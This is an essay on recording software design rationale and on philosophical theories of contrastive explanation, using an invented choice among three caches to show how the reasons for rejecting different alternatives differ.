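# Design rationale and contrastive explanation: recording why a design is this way rather than another

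## A design decision, its rejected alternatives and three kinds of reason

Design rationale is the reasons for a design decision, including the alternatives that the designers considered and why they rejected them. The study of it began around 1970, when the design theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague W. R. Kunz devised a way to record planning debates as questions, competing answers and arguments about those answers. Early work dealt with buildings and cities. Interest spread to software and mechanical engineering in the 1980s, as Dutoit, McCall and colleagues recount in *Rationale Management in Software Engineering*. Rittel thought of design problems as open-ended and controversial. He believed that no objective test could settle a disagreement between designers, so they had to settle it by judgement, and partly by politics. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) sets out this view,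 in which a rationale is a network of design questions, selected and rejected answers, and arguments for and against each answer.

A finished product shows what its designers built but little about why. Carroll and Rosson, in *Design Rationale as Theory*, list the reasons for a computer system's features and "the reasons against features it does not have" among the things the system does not itself express. Someone inspecting the system can start from a feature and guess at its purpose, but has no such starting point for a feature that is missing.

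One common list of what a rationale should contain has five entries: the reasons behind the decision, its justification, the alternatives considered, the trade-offs, and the argument that led to the decision. The list is still in use. *ClearFairy* (2025), a system that questions web designers about their work, gives a language model nearly the same one, without the trade-offs. But *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no standard definition, and the definitions it collects differ on whether a rationale must include alternatives. One requires a problem, alternative solutions, and arguments for or against them. Another requires only a solution with the arguments that support or oppose it. The paper's own working definition is a set of one or more arguments about the decision, so a single advantage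 of the chosen design would be enough, even if no alternatives were recorded.

Developers often don't write down even the thin version. Zhou and colleagues blame a lack of motivation and effort. Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, describe reasons scattered across conversations, meetings and chat logs, which later developers and AI coding agents must piece together. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of the AI tools that developers want, includes a system for tracing decisions, because some of the rationale is known only to engineers who may have moved on.

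The rationale for one change to OkHttp, a widely used software library for web requests, was scattered, with no single document containing the goal, the need and the alternatives. A developer removed the code that supported ALPN, an extension that lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. The message attached to the change read "Dropping ALPN support". Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the rest of the rationale in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. A comment in the code mentioned a concurrency bug in Android 4.4, and two discussion threads described the crash it caused. One of those threads also included the alternatives, which were small workarounds for users until a fix in Android became widely available.

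### Choosing a cache

In a smaller, invented case, a software team must choose a cache, which stores recently used data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it again. The team wants the shortest possible delay, and the cache can use at most 512 MB of memory. There are three candidates.

| Cache | Delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 ms | 400 MB |
| B | 35 ms | 100 MB |
| C | 15 ms | 900 MB |

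The team picks A. C's licence forbids resale, and the company plans to sell the product that contains the cache, but this is missing from the table because nobody wrote it into the requirements.

This is a trivial optimisation problem. If d(x) is the delay of cache x and m(x) is its memory, the team wants the x with the smallest d(x) among those with m(x) ≤ 512. The limit rules out C, and the solution is whichever of A and B has a delay of 20 rather than 35.

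"Why A?" can mean "why A rather than B?" or "why A rather than C?", and the two questions have different answers. In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", philosophers call P, the thing that happened, the *fact*, and Q, the thing that did not, the *foil*. With B as the foil, the answer is delay: both caches fit, and A is 15 ms quicker. Memory cannot be part of that answer, because B uses 300 MB less than A. With C as the foil, the answer is memory and the licence, since C needs 388 MB more than the limit allows. Delay now counts against A, which is 5 ms slower than C. Philosophers disagree about what in general makes an answer to such a question correct, but these two answers are clearly not interchangeable.

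So a busy engineer might naturally write "chose A for speed", which correctly explains why A was chosen over B but gives the wrong reason for rejecting C. Another natural note, "chose A because it fits in memory", gives the right reason for rejecting C (leaving the licence aside) but doesn't explain why A was chosen over B.

B and C were also rejected in different ways. B lost to the chosen design on delay, so it would need a delay under 20 ms to win, and shrinking it to 10 MB would not help. C exceeded the memory limit, so its delay was never compared. If the limit rose to 900 MB, C would win on the written requirements. Suppose the company buys bigger servers two years later and raises the limit to 1,024 MB. An engineer who finds the note "C: too much memory" would reasonably switch to C to save 5 ms, and the company would then ship a product it has no right to sell.

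*HCI in the software process*, a textbook chapter on the design of interactive systems, recommends recording rejected options for a similar reason. When the context changes, a later designer can re-examine them to see whether any has become more attractive. The chapter also gives a reason that applies when nothing has changed. The space of possible designs is usually far too large to search, so the designer may well have missed the best one. If she lists every alternative she considered, an engineer who later comes across an option such as C can tell whether she missed it or rejected it.

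The five entries for the cache are short. The reasons are the delay and the memory limit, and the alternatives are B and C. The argument, given above, is that C exceeds the memory limit and A has a shorter delay than B. The trade-offs are between memory and delay. Moving from B to A takes 300 MB more memory and saves 15 ms, or 20 MB for each millisecond. Moving from A to C would take another 500 MB and save 5 ms, or 100 MB for each millisecond. A team with no hard limit might have stopped at A for that reason alone, which will be useful to know once the limit goes up. The licence complicates the fifth entry, the justification.

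A foil need not be a rejected alternative, though. Sun and colleagues count as alternatives only solutions that developers discussed but did not implement. Someone might reasonably ask why the team chose A rather than no cache at all, and there may be a good answer. But if the team never considered going without a cache, it had no reason for rejecting that option, and even a careful record of its discussions could not contain one.

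### Operative, justifying and stated reasons

The licence is a good reason not to choose C, but we can't tell from the case as described so far whether it was the team's reason.

An *operative reason* is a consideration that affected what the team chose. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a choice, whether or not it influenced the chooser. A *stated reason* is the one that a person or an AI system gives for the choice. Terms for the first two vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses "normative" for reasons that favour an action and "motivating" for reasons for which someone acts. Singh notes in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* that T. M. Scanlon calls the latter "operative". In the encyclopedia's example, a finance minister brings in a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity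 is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt minister might bring it in because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

Even if nobody on the cache team is corrupt, the reasons that justify rejecting C can differ from the operative ones. Suppose no one read C's licence, and the team rejected C because it needed 900 MB of memory. Memory was then the operative reason, and the licence was a justifying reason that played no part in the decision. Suppose instead that the lead engineer read the licence on the first day and dropped C at once, and a colleague added the memory figure later to complete the table. The licence was then the operative reason, and memory played no part. The design note could truthfully read "C: over the memory limit" in both cases.

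The two histories differ in what the team would have done had C needed only 500 MB. The team that never read the licence would have chosen C, while the team whose lead had read it would still have chosen A. A list of true facts about the three caches is not enough to tell which team this was. The encyclopedia makes the same point with the example of a person who has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but who may act on only one of them.

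An operative reason can also be false. Singh describes a woman who takes allergy medicine because she wrongly believes that she is having an allergic reaction. Suppose, in the same way, that B's 35 ms came from a badly configured test and that B really takes 18 ms. The wrong figure still explains why the team passed over B. It gives nobody a reason to keep A, and by the team's own criteria B should have won. (Some philosophers would call the false figure only an apparent reason. For design records the label matters less than keeping the figure, along with where it came from.)

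It is harder to say whether the licence can count as a reason if nobody knew about it. The encyclopedia discusses Judith Thomson's example in which flipping a light switch at home will, through a freak coincidence, badly burn the neighbour. Some philosophers hold that a fact affects what a person ought to do only if that person knows it or could know it. Others give two verdicts, one based on all the facts and one based on the facts the person had. I think the second approach suits engineering better, at least in most design reviews, because both verdicts are useful.

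A manager judging whether the team did its job properly should look at what the team knew or could easily have found out. An engineer about to replace A needs all the facts, so for the engineer the licence is a justifying reason against C even if no one had read it.

A person can approve a decision and give a sound reason that did not actually persuade them. If an AI agent recommends A and an engineer approves it with the note "lowest delay within the limit", the comparison may have persuaded her, or the recommendation may have. *Everything but the Software* (2026) argues that an approval record alone cannot establish that a person weighed the alternatives independently. It cites a randomised study by the AI company Anthropic in which 50 analysts worked with an agent that had a randomly assigned preference. Across four analytical decisions, the analysts' choices matched that preference 86%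 of the time. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the preferences and used only one model and one farming-analysis task, so the figure does not carry over to software. The paper proposes writing down the alternatives and the person's own reasons before accepting the agent's recommendation. This takes little effort and sounds sensible, but the paper did not test it.

Sometimes nobody could have stated an operative reason at the time. According to *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1996), a later version of the 1991 paper, designers make some decisions implicitly, in the act of building, through reasoning they cannot consciously access. Any reason they give for such a decision is one they worked out afterwards.

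Writers on design rationale do not always distinguish these kinds of reason. Dutoit and colleagues first define rationale as "the justification behind decisions" and a few pages later as "the reasoning that goes into determining the design of the artifact". For the team that never read the licence, only a rationale of the first sort should include it. Other researchers have chosen one meaning. In *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, MacLean, Young and colleagues say that their analysis of a design and its possible alternatives is a separate product that designers construct alongside the artifact, not a record of the design process. Such an analysis can give excellent justifying reasons and leave the operative ones unknown.

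### Four ways to keep or recover the reasons

Dutoit and colleagues consider it impossible to represent the complete rationale of even a small system, and the 1996 paper warns that the attempt would take too much effort away from designing. Engineers disagree about what to do instead. Some, following Rittel, would record the argument in a structured form as it happens; *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) applies a version of this to programming with AI agents. Others would keep only a short record of each important decision, with its context and consequences. A third option is to write little at the time and reconstruct the reasons later from messages, reviews and code, as Sun and colleagues try to do with a language model. The team could also test the alternatives again instead of relying on memory. When someone asks why the product does not use C, an engineer would put C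 in and measure the result. This would reveal the 15 ms and the 900 MB, but not the licence.

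## What makes an answer to "why this rather than that?" correct

However a team records its reasons, later readers need a way to tell a right answer to "why this rather than that?" from a wrong one. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1970s about what makes such an answer right. Their examples are mostly diseases, famines and bank robberies, but the same difficulties also arise in engineering decisions.

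An event has many causes, and most of them do not explain it. Lipton notes in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event can also depend on who is asking. A peasant in India may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

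### One sentence, several questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and represents every why-question as a triple (P, X, R). The *topic* P is the proposition that the questioner wants explained. The *contrast class* X is a set of alternatives that includes P. The *relevance relation* R determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. P is the fact, and the other members of X are the foils.

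The same words can express several such triples. Shan's example in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* is "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" The question may be why the sample burned green rather than yellow, and a chemist could answer with the colour of light that hot copper gives off. If the question is why it burned green rather than not burning at all, the heat of the flame is a better answer. The question may also be why this sample burned rather than the others, and the answer may be that nobody lit the others. Van Fraassen gives a similar example in *The Scientific Image* (1980), the book that contains his theory. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit. Van Fraassen traces the idea to unpublished work that Bengt Hannson circulated in 1974.

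Two people can ask a why-question with the same topic and contrast class and still want different answers. Someone who asks why blood circulates through the body may want the mechanism, which is that the heart pumps it, or the function, which is to supply the tissues with oxygen. The relevance relation specifies which kind of answer is wanted. For a question about a design, it can separate a request for operative reasons from a request for justifying ones.

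A why-question can also rest on a false presupposition. On van Fraassen's account, it presupposes that the topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that at least one relevant proposition is true. If a product contains two components, nobody can explain why it contains one rather than the other, so the proper response is to correct the questioner.

A good answer favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and van Fraassen judges this by how the answer changes their probabilities. He sets aside the knowledge that the topic happened, because including it would make the topic's probability 1 whatever the answer was. An answer can favour the topic even while lowering its probability. In his example there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Before the answer, the topic and nine others each have a probability of 0.099. Afterwards, the topic has a probability of 0.090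 and every other outcome has less than 0.001.

An answer that seems good can also become irrelevant once we know another one. At one university, each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women had a lower admission rate overall because they tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants. "Janet is a woman" therefore seems to help explain why the university turned Janet down, but it adds nothing once we know that she applied to the history department. Similarly, the design note "Rejected: small supplier" may have seemed to give the reason only because small suppliers often had no spare parts in stock.

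Van Fraassen says he has less confidence in these rules for grading answers than in the rest of the theory, and he gives no formula for combining them. Critics argue that if context can make any relation count as relevance, then any truth can explain any other. Van Fraassen does allow only factors that science already counts as relevant to be explanatory, but there are a great many of these, and which of them matter still depends on context. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) goes further and rejects the view that the truth of an explanation depends on relevance and contrast supplied by context. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) keeps the role of context but assumes little more than that "why" and "because" are about what depends on what. It derives several hallmarks of explanation from the way people talk to each other.

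### From exclusion to difference

"Favours" is vague, and several philosophers have tried to replace it with a condition on causes. The simplest proposal, which Lipton associates with Dennis Temple, is to explain P and then point out that since P happened, Q could not have.

This fails whenever P and Q could both have happened. Smith has paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and Jones does not. We can explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis by pointing out that only Smith had syphilis, even though Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from falling ill.

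The two-step account also fails where P does rule out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race held at high altitude, where he runs especially well. That explains why he won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Johnson's win ruled out a win by either rival, so on the two-step account, whatever explains his win should also explain why he won rather than either of them. In the cache example, the account would let "chose A for speed" explain why C was rejected, even though C was faster.

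David Lewis proposed that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, in 1979 he went to Monash University in Australia rather than to Oxford. Monash's invitation explains this because it was a cause of his going there and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. He also went because he wanted to go somewhere he had good friends. But he had good friends in Oxford too, so the same wish would have been a cause of his going there, and it does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

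In Lipton's counterexample, Oxford invites Lewis as well. The Monash invitation is still a cause of his going to Monash, and it still would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Applying the test to invitations in general would fix this case, since an invitation would have been a cause of going to either place, but it gives the wrong answer in the original story, where only Monash invited him. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the revised test rules out a good explanation.

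It is easy to make this mistake in a design record. A team might write that it chose a component because "its supplier offered us a support contract." That contract may well be a cause of the choice, and it would never have led the team to choose the other supplier's product. But if the other supplier offered an identical contract, the recorded reason doesn't explain why the team chose one product rather than the other.

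Lipton's own proposal, the *difference condition*, is that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. He took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for a possible cause present only in the first. Smith's syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, has paresis, but it would not if Jones had also had syphilis. Similarly, the Monash invitation explains Lewis's choice only if Oxford did not invite him too. Van Fraassen's version of the paresis case also fits the condition. A mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, and the answer is his untreated syphilis. If she asks why he has it rather than the other members of his country club, who all have a history of untreated syphilis, there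 is no answer.

The difference condition is the most useful of these rules for someone reading a design record, because they can check whether the reason stated for the chosen option also applied to the rejected one. When the condition is applied to a decision, though, a "cause" has to be an operative reason, meaning one the team acted on. A real difference between the options cannot explain the team's choice if nobody on the team knew about it.

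Lipton calls his account "clearly too simple as it stands" and lists what it leaves open. One problem is how broadly to describe the cause. Both caches in the earlier example had a measured delay, but only one had a delay of 20 ms, so whether they differ depends on how broadly we describe the delay. Another problem is which absence matters. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton thinks the right comparison is usually clear in practice, but he has no principle for identifying it.

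Sometimes there is no second case to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is only one thermometer. Lipton also does not settle whether the counterpart need only be missing or must also be something that would have caused Q. And there may be several differences, some of which favor the other outcome. This is common in design, where the chosen option is usually worse than its rival in some respect. The difference condition does not show how to weigh that disadvantage against the other differences.

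Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that Lipton looks for two separate histories where there is often only one. Willy Sutton robbed the bank rather than the candy store because he believed the bank had more money and he wanted as much money as he could get. The same belief and desire led him to choose the bank and reject the store, so there is no need to look for a cause in the bank's history that is missing from the store's. Most design decisions are similar, since a single comparison leads the designer to choose one option and reject the other. A defender of Lipton could reply that the bank's having more money is itself the difference. But that difference affected Sutton only through the comparison he made, so a record that lists the options' properties without the comparison leaves out what led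 to the decision.

### Why name a foil at all

Lipton argues that people ask about a specific foil because "why P?" often amounts to asking what would have been different earlier if P had not happened, which is too vague to answer. For example, Johnson could have lost in any number of ways, but if we ask why he won rather than Christie, we need only consider how things would have been if Christie had won.

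The foil also determines which part of the past we take for granted. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we take for granted everything the two men have in common, even if we don't yet know what that is, and look only for differences between them. When we ask why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, we take its lack of food stores for granted. If we instead compare India with other countries that had a drought but no famine, we take the drought for granted.

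Lipton's clearest practical case is a car belching black smoke. A complete scientific explanation would deduce the smoke from laws of nature and starting conditions. But many of the causes it included would also be causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of those might stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would be more useful to the owner, because it picks out what to repair. Similarly, an engineer who inherits a design needs a full history of how a component came to be there less than an account of what would have had to be different for the team to pick the alternative.

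### One place or two cases

The phrase "rather than" covers two kinds of comparison, and Gijsbers (2011) argues in *Explanation and determination* that confusing them has caused much of the trouble. A foil is *compatible* with the fact if both could have happened, as Smith and Jones could both have developed paresis, and *incompatible* if only one could, as when Adam either eats the apple or throws it away.

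Gijsbers holds that a question with a compatible foil is two questions. "Why does Smith rather than Jones have paresis?" asks why Smith has it rather than not having it, and why Jones does not have it rather than having it. A good answer applies the same generalisation twice, once to each man. With an incompatible foil there is only one question. If Jones beat Smith to the only first prize in an essay competition, explaining Jones's win also explains why Smith did not win, so the rule that the best essay wins needs to be applied only once, to the fact that Jones wrote the better essay.

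On this view, the options in a contrast class must exclude each other. If Adam planned to eat both the apple and the pear and happened to start with the apple, the question "why the apple rather than the pear?" rests on a mistake, because the real options were the apple alone, the pear alone, or both. Lipton does not require this. If he asks why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize and learns that the committee sometimes awards two, he would not withdraw the question. Lipton seems right about how people talk, but Gijsbers's version makes it clearer what the answer has to cover.

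Options that compete for one role in a design are incompatible because only one can fill it. A company can run two databases, but if the plan calls for a single database to hold the customer records, choosing one means rejecting the other. So a record needs to include what the options were competing for. Otherwise, a designer who reads "chose database A over B" ten years later may not realise that the team could have used both for different jobs, or that it had ruled this out for a separate reason, such as the cost of training staff on two systems.

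Engineers also ask questions with compatible foils. "Why does our product use A when the sister product uses B?" concerns two decisions, and the two teams could have chosen the same thing. A record of one decision can supply only half of the answer.

### Taking the choice between P and Q as given

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, developed an account that uses probabilities instead of missing counterparts. As Sober sets it out, a fact X is relevant to the question "why P rather than Q?" when

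Pr(P | X and K and (P or Q)) ≠ Pr(P | K and (P or Q)).

K stands for background assumptions, and "or" means that exactly one of the two is true. We take it as given that either P or Q happened, then ask whether learning X changes the probability that it was P.

An example of Lipton's, discussed by Gijsbers, shows the advantage of Hitchcock's formula. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Suppose that without this preference he has a 10% chance of seeing each play and an 80% chance of doing something else. Given that he saw one of the two, the probability that it was *Jumpers* is 0.5. If the preference changes the chances to 18% for *Jumpers* and 2% for *Candide*, that probability rises to 0.9, although he is no more likely to go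 to the theatre than before. Hitchcock's formula therefore correctly counts the preference as relevant to the choice of play.

Sober objects that the formula treats P and Q alike. The same preference also changes the probability of *Candide*, from 0.5 to 0.1. If Lipton had gone to *Candide* that night, his taste for contemporary plays would pass the test for explaining why he saw *Candide* rather than *Jumpers*. According to Sober, Hitchcock equates providing relevant information with providing an explanation, so he can't reply that the formula is only about relevance and that relevance falls short of explanation.

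Sober also sees no reason why everyone must take "P or Q" as given. Someone can ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without assuming that these were the only places he might have robbed. The assumption is often more natural in a design decision, at least once the team has a shortlist of two. But it hides how the team narrowed its options, so a reader can have a correct explanation of the final choice and still not know why a third option never made the shortlist.

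Under Sober's own rule, X explains why P rather than Q only if three conditions hold. First, X, P and not-Q must all be true. Second, X must adequately describe events or processes that caused P and prevented Q, whether through one common cause or separate ones. Third, X must make P more probable than Q. If Lipton's taste gives him an 18% chance of seeing *Jumpers* and a 2% chance of seeing *Candide*, it explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* but could never explain the opposite choice.

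### Outcomes that could have gone the other way

The disagreement is sharpest over chance events. Lewis held that we can explain a chance event by giving information about its causes, but can never explain why it happened rather than the alternative. The alternative would have had exactly the same causal history, so nothing in that history distinguishes the two outcomes. Hitchcock calls this kind of compromise untenable. He argues that if we can explain outcomes that were not certain to happen, we can also explain why they happened rather than an alternative.

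Sober's rule gives an intermediate result. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red. The urn's contents explain why a red ball is red rather than green, but not why a green ball is green rather than red, since they made red more likely. They do explain why a green ball is green rather than purple, because the urn has no purple balls. If 1,000 draws gave 795 red balls and 205 green ones, the urn's contents would explain why the ball was one colour rather than the other only in the 795 red cases. A theory that traced the exact motion of the hand and the balls could explain all 1,000, but it might need a separate physical explanation for each draw. Sober sees a distinct virtue in the single general explanation, because it unifies the draws.

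The rule also applies to paresis, which only a minority of people with advanced syphilis develop. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, because Jones, who did not have syphilis, could not have developed it. On Sober's rule, it does not explain why Smith has paresis rather than not having it, since even with syphilis he was more likely not to develop it. Gijsbers thinks both explanations are good. Settling this seems to require a judgement about whether an explanation must make the fact it explains the more likely outcome, and people's intuitions about that differ.

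For a case closer to design, suppose a team compares two motors in a test and buys the winner. The test is noisy and real chance affects the result, so the more efficient motor wins only seven times in ten. Under Sober's rule, the motors' true efficiencies can explain why one won rather than the other only if the more efficient one won. Under Hitchcock's formula, they are relevant whichever motor won, and on Lewis's view they never explain the contrast. But on all three accounts, the test score can explain why the team bought that motor, because the score determined the purchase.

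If two suppliers are equally good, a manager might toss a fair coin and choose the first if it lands heads. The coin landing heads then explains why the manager chose the first supplier rather than the second, although the coin's fairness does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. The honest entry in the design record is that the manager tossed a coin. Someone who later cited quality as the reason would be recording an operative reason that did not exist.

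### Is every explanation contrastive?

Van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel held that every explanation has a foil, even if a plain "why P?" leaves it unstated. Philosophers call this position contrastivism. In Garfinkel's example, a priest asks Willy Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than living honestly. Shan reports that Petri Ylikoski defends a milder form of contrastivism, which holds that everything we explain *can* be analysed as a contrast and that doing so is more fruitful than not.

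A contrastivist has to limit which foils count, since "why does two plus two make four rather than London being in Asia?" is not a sensible question. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, treats a request for explanation as a kind of objection, like a roommate's complaint about unwashed dishes. The foil must be something that a member of the relevant community could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. Copernicus's critics asked why the stars look fixed rather than shifting through the year, because a moving Earth seemed to imply that they should shift. He replied that the stars only appear fixed because they are much further away than anyone had assumed. Similarly, people in design reviews often ask "why didn't you just use the standard part?" because it was reasonable to expect the standard part, and the team owes them an answer.

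Opponents of contrastivism include Michael Strevens and Paul Markwick. Strevens argues, in Shan's summary, that a contrastivist must read "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?". Answering that would require explaining why not-P failed to happen, which a plain explanation of P does not require. The contrastivist can reply that the foil could be something more specific than not-P. The dispute then depends on whether some explanations have no foil at all. Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, thinks some do. A person could want to know why copper burns with a green flame without wondering why the flame is green rather than red.

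One response is that such a person is asking why the flame is green rather than not green. In 2011 Gijsbers defended this reading because it gives a single theory for all explanations. Shan quotes a later paper in which Gijsbers says this move is made only to save the contrastive view. The move seems rather empty, since adding "rather than not green" rules out nothing that "green" did not already rule out.

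Those who deny that contrasts are fundamental have to analyze "why P rather than Q?" in terms of plain explanations, and each attempt faces an objection. Explaining P and not-Q separately is not enough. The fact that Donald Trump won a majority of electoral votes explains why he became president in 2016, but anyone who asks why he rather than Hillary Clinton became president wants to know why he won those votes and she did not. David-Hillel Ruben suggested adding that P "eclipsed" Q, roughly that it prevented Q from happening, but this again gets Smith and Jones wrong. Hitchcock's approach, which explains P while taking "P or Q" as given, seems more promising to Shan, though a contrastivist could accept it and say that assuming "P or Q" is just another way of stating the contrast.

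In the theatre example, if a preference for contemporary plays explains why Lipton went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, then explaining the plain fact is not part of explaining the contrast. John Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this implausible, because someone may hate contemporary plays and hate older ones even more. The preference would still explain which of the two plays that person saw, but it would be a bizarre reason for going to the theatre. His argument seems right, and engineers often do something similar when they write a note praising the least bad option without admitting that every option was bad.

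In the later paper, Gijsbers tried to reconcile the two camps. He treats a contrastive explanation as a partial explanation of a plain fact, and a plain explanation as the full one, which would cover every possible contrast. The camps then have little left to argue about except which kind deserves the name "explanation". Shan objects that if a plain explanation must cover every contrast, nobody has ever given one, as Gijsbers accepts. The explanations people do give involve several contrasts at once, so Shan doubts that sorting explanations into contrastive and non-contrastive is still useful. Shan suggests that philosophers may need a contrast-free theory of why explanations are relative to a questioner.

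This dispute matters little when the options are listed, because the list supplies the foils and both camps agree that "why A rather than B?" is a good question. It matters more when the record lists no alternatives. Contrastivists would then say that nobody knows what a reason like "for reliability" was meant to explain, while their opponents would say that it explains the choice, but not very fully.

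### Reasons to do one thing rather than another

Some philosophers hold that reasons for action, like explanations, are contrastive. On their view, a consideration counts in favour of doing one thing rather than another, and may not count in favour of doing it rather than a third thing. For example, being short of time is a reason to fly rather than take the train, but not to take that flight rather than a faster one. On the ordinary view, a consideration counts in favour of an action without reference to any alternative, with more or less weight, and we compare actions by comparing these weights.

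This fits the way people talk about choices from a shortlist, and it explains why the same property can be an advantage in one comparison and useless in the next. But the ordinary view also explains such comparisons well. Being short of time counts in favour of any quick way of travelling, and it favours the flight over the train simply because the flight is quicker. The ordinary view also lets us say directly that all the options are poor, whereas a contrastive reason to choose the best of them leaves this out unless doing nothing is one of the alternatives. A designer can accept that explanations of choices need foils without deciding whether reasons do too.

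Elzein (2019) describes philosophers who think we can hold someone morally responsible for a choice only if we can causally explain why they made it rather than an alternative. On this view, a record with no foils would be a poor basis for blaming or crediting the engineer who made the decision.

### What a record would have to contain

Suppose a team chose option A for part of a design and rejected option B. The accounts differ on how much the record must contain to explain this choice.

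| Account | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Temple | Why the team chose A, and that only one option could fill the place |
| Van Fraassen | The alternatives in play, what kind of reason the record gives, and a fact that favours A over the others |
| Lewis | A cause of choosing A that would not have been a cause of choosing B |
| Lipton | An operative reason for choosing A, and the fact that B had no counterpart to it |
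| Hitchcock | That the choice lay between A and B, and a fact that changes the probability of A given that choice |
| Sober | What led the team to A and away from B, and grounds for thinking that it made A the more likely choice |

Only Temple's account lets the team leave out everything about B except that it was rejected. On Lipton's account, a reader must know something about B to check the reason. Recording this takes modest extra work. Five options form ten pairs, but the team has to explain only four contrasts, one for each rejected option, because nobody needs to know why one rejected option was better or worse than another. A single fact may also cover several contrasts.

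Gijsbers also argues that the answer needs a contrast of its own, as in "Lipton saw *Jumpers* because he prefers contemporary plays *to older ones*". This helps to explain why some true statements make bad explanations. "This salt dissolved because a wizard put a dissolving spell on it" is a bad explanation even if the wizard did cast the spell, because it suggests a contrast with salt that has no spell on it, which dissolves just as well. In a design record, "we chose this library because it is open source" misleads in the same way if all the candidates were open source. Writing down both sides of the contrast, as in "a delay of 20 ms rather than 35", makes the mistake easy to notice.

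If Gijsbers is right that a full explanation would cover every contrast, no record can be complete, and the team has to decide which foils to record. A sensible test, borrowed from Khalifa, is to include the options that a competent colleague would have expected. These may include one the team never discussed, such as the standard part, and the honest entry is then that nobody considered it. A later engineer can't learn from the record how that option would have performed, but might from a causal model of the design. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) works out contrastive explanation for models of that kind.

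Van Fraassen's relevance relation adds one more item: whether each entry gives an operative or a justifying reason. On the causal accounts, a correct answer to why the team chose as it did must give the operative reason.

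## The case for recording design as an argument while it happens

A team's operative reasons are easiest to find while its members are still discussing them. Horst Rittel and Werner Kunz had a broader purpose in recording such discussions. Rittel called the open-ended, controversial problems of design "wicked". One example is choosing a motorway route when residents, shopkeepers and drivers want different things. By 1967 he was convinced that such problems were fundamentally different from the well-defined problems of science, and he called for an "argumentative approach" to them. On this view, designing is arguing, either with other people or with oneself.

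If design is an argument, a record of it lets outsiders trace how designers reached a decision and challenge it. Rittel believed that users often stayed out of design because they could not see which questions and answers the designers were considering. He wanted the designers' reasoning to be a glass box instead of a black one. He also expected that if more people joined in early, some would notice difficulties the designer had missed, or argue that her problem was only a symptom of a larger one.

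### Issues, positions and arguments

Kunz and Rittel called their notation the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS). Its first users worked on paper, and despite the name it is not software. An *issue* is a question, and a *position* is a proposed answer to it. An *argument* supports or opposes a position or another argument, usually in one to three sentences. When the group accepts a position, that is the issue's *resolution*. Debating one issue tends to raise others, so the notation also has links between issues. One issue can be more general than another, follow from it logically, come after it in time, replace it or resemble it.

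Rittel used IBIS in the 1970s and 1980s on large planning projects for the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German government. Dutoit and colleagues estimate that a typical project had 30 to 50 issues.

For the cache decision, a record of the team's meeting might look like this:

- Issue: Which cache should the product use?
  - Position: cache A
    - For: its delay is only 20 ms.
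  - Position: cache B
    - For: it needs only 100 MB.
  - Position: cache C
    - For: its delay is only 15 ms.
    - Against: it needs 900 MB, and the limit is 512 MB.
      - Against this argument: bigger servers are cheap.
  - Resolution: cache A

The remark about servers would probably raise a second issue, "How much memory may the cache use?", with its own positions and a link to the issue above.

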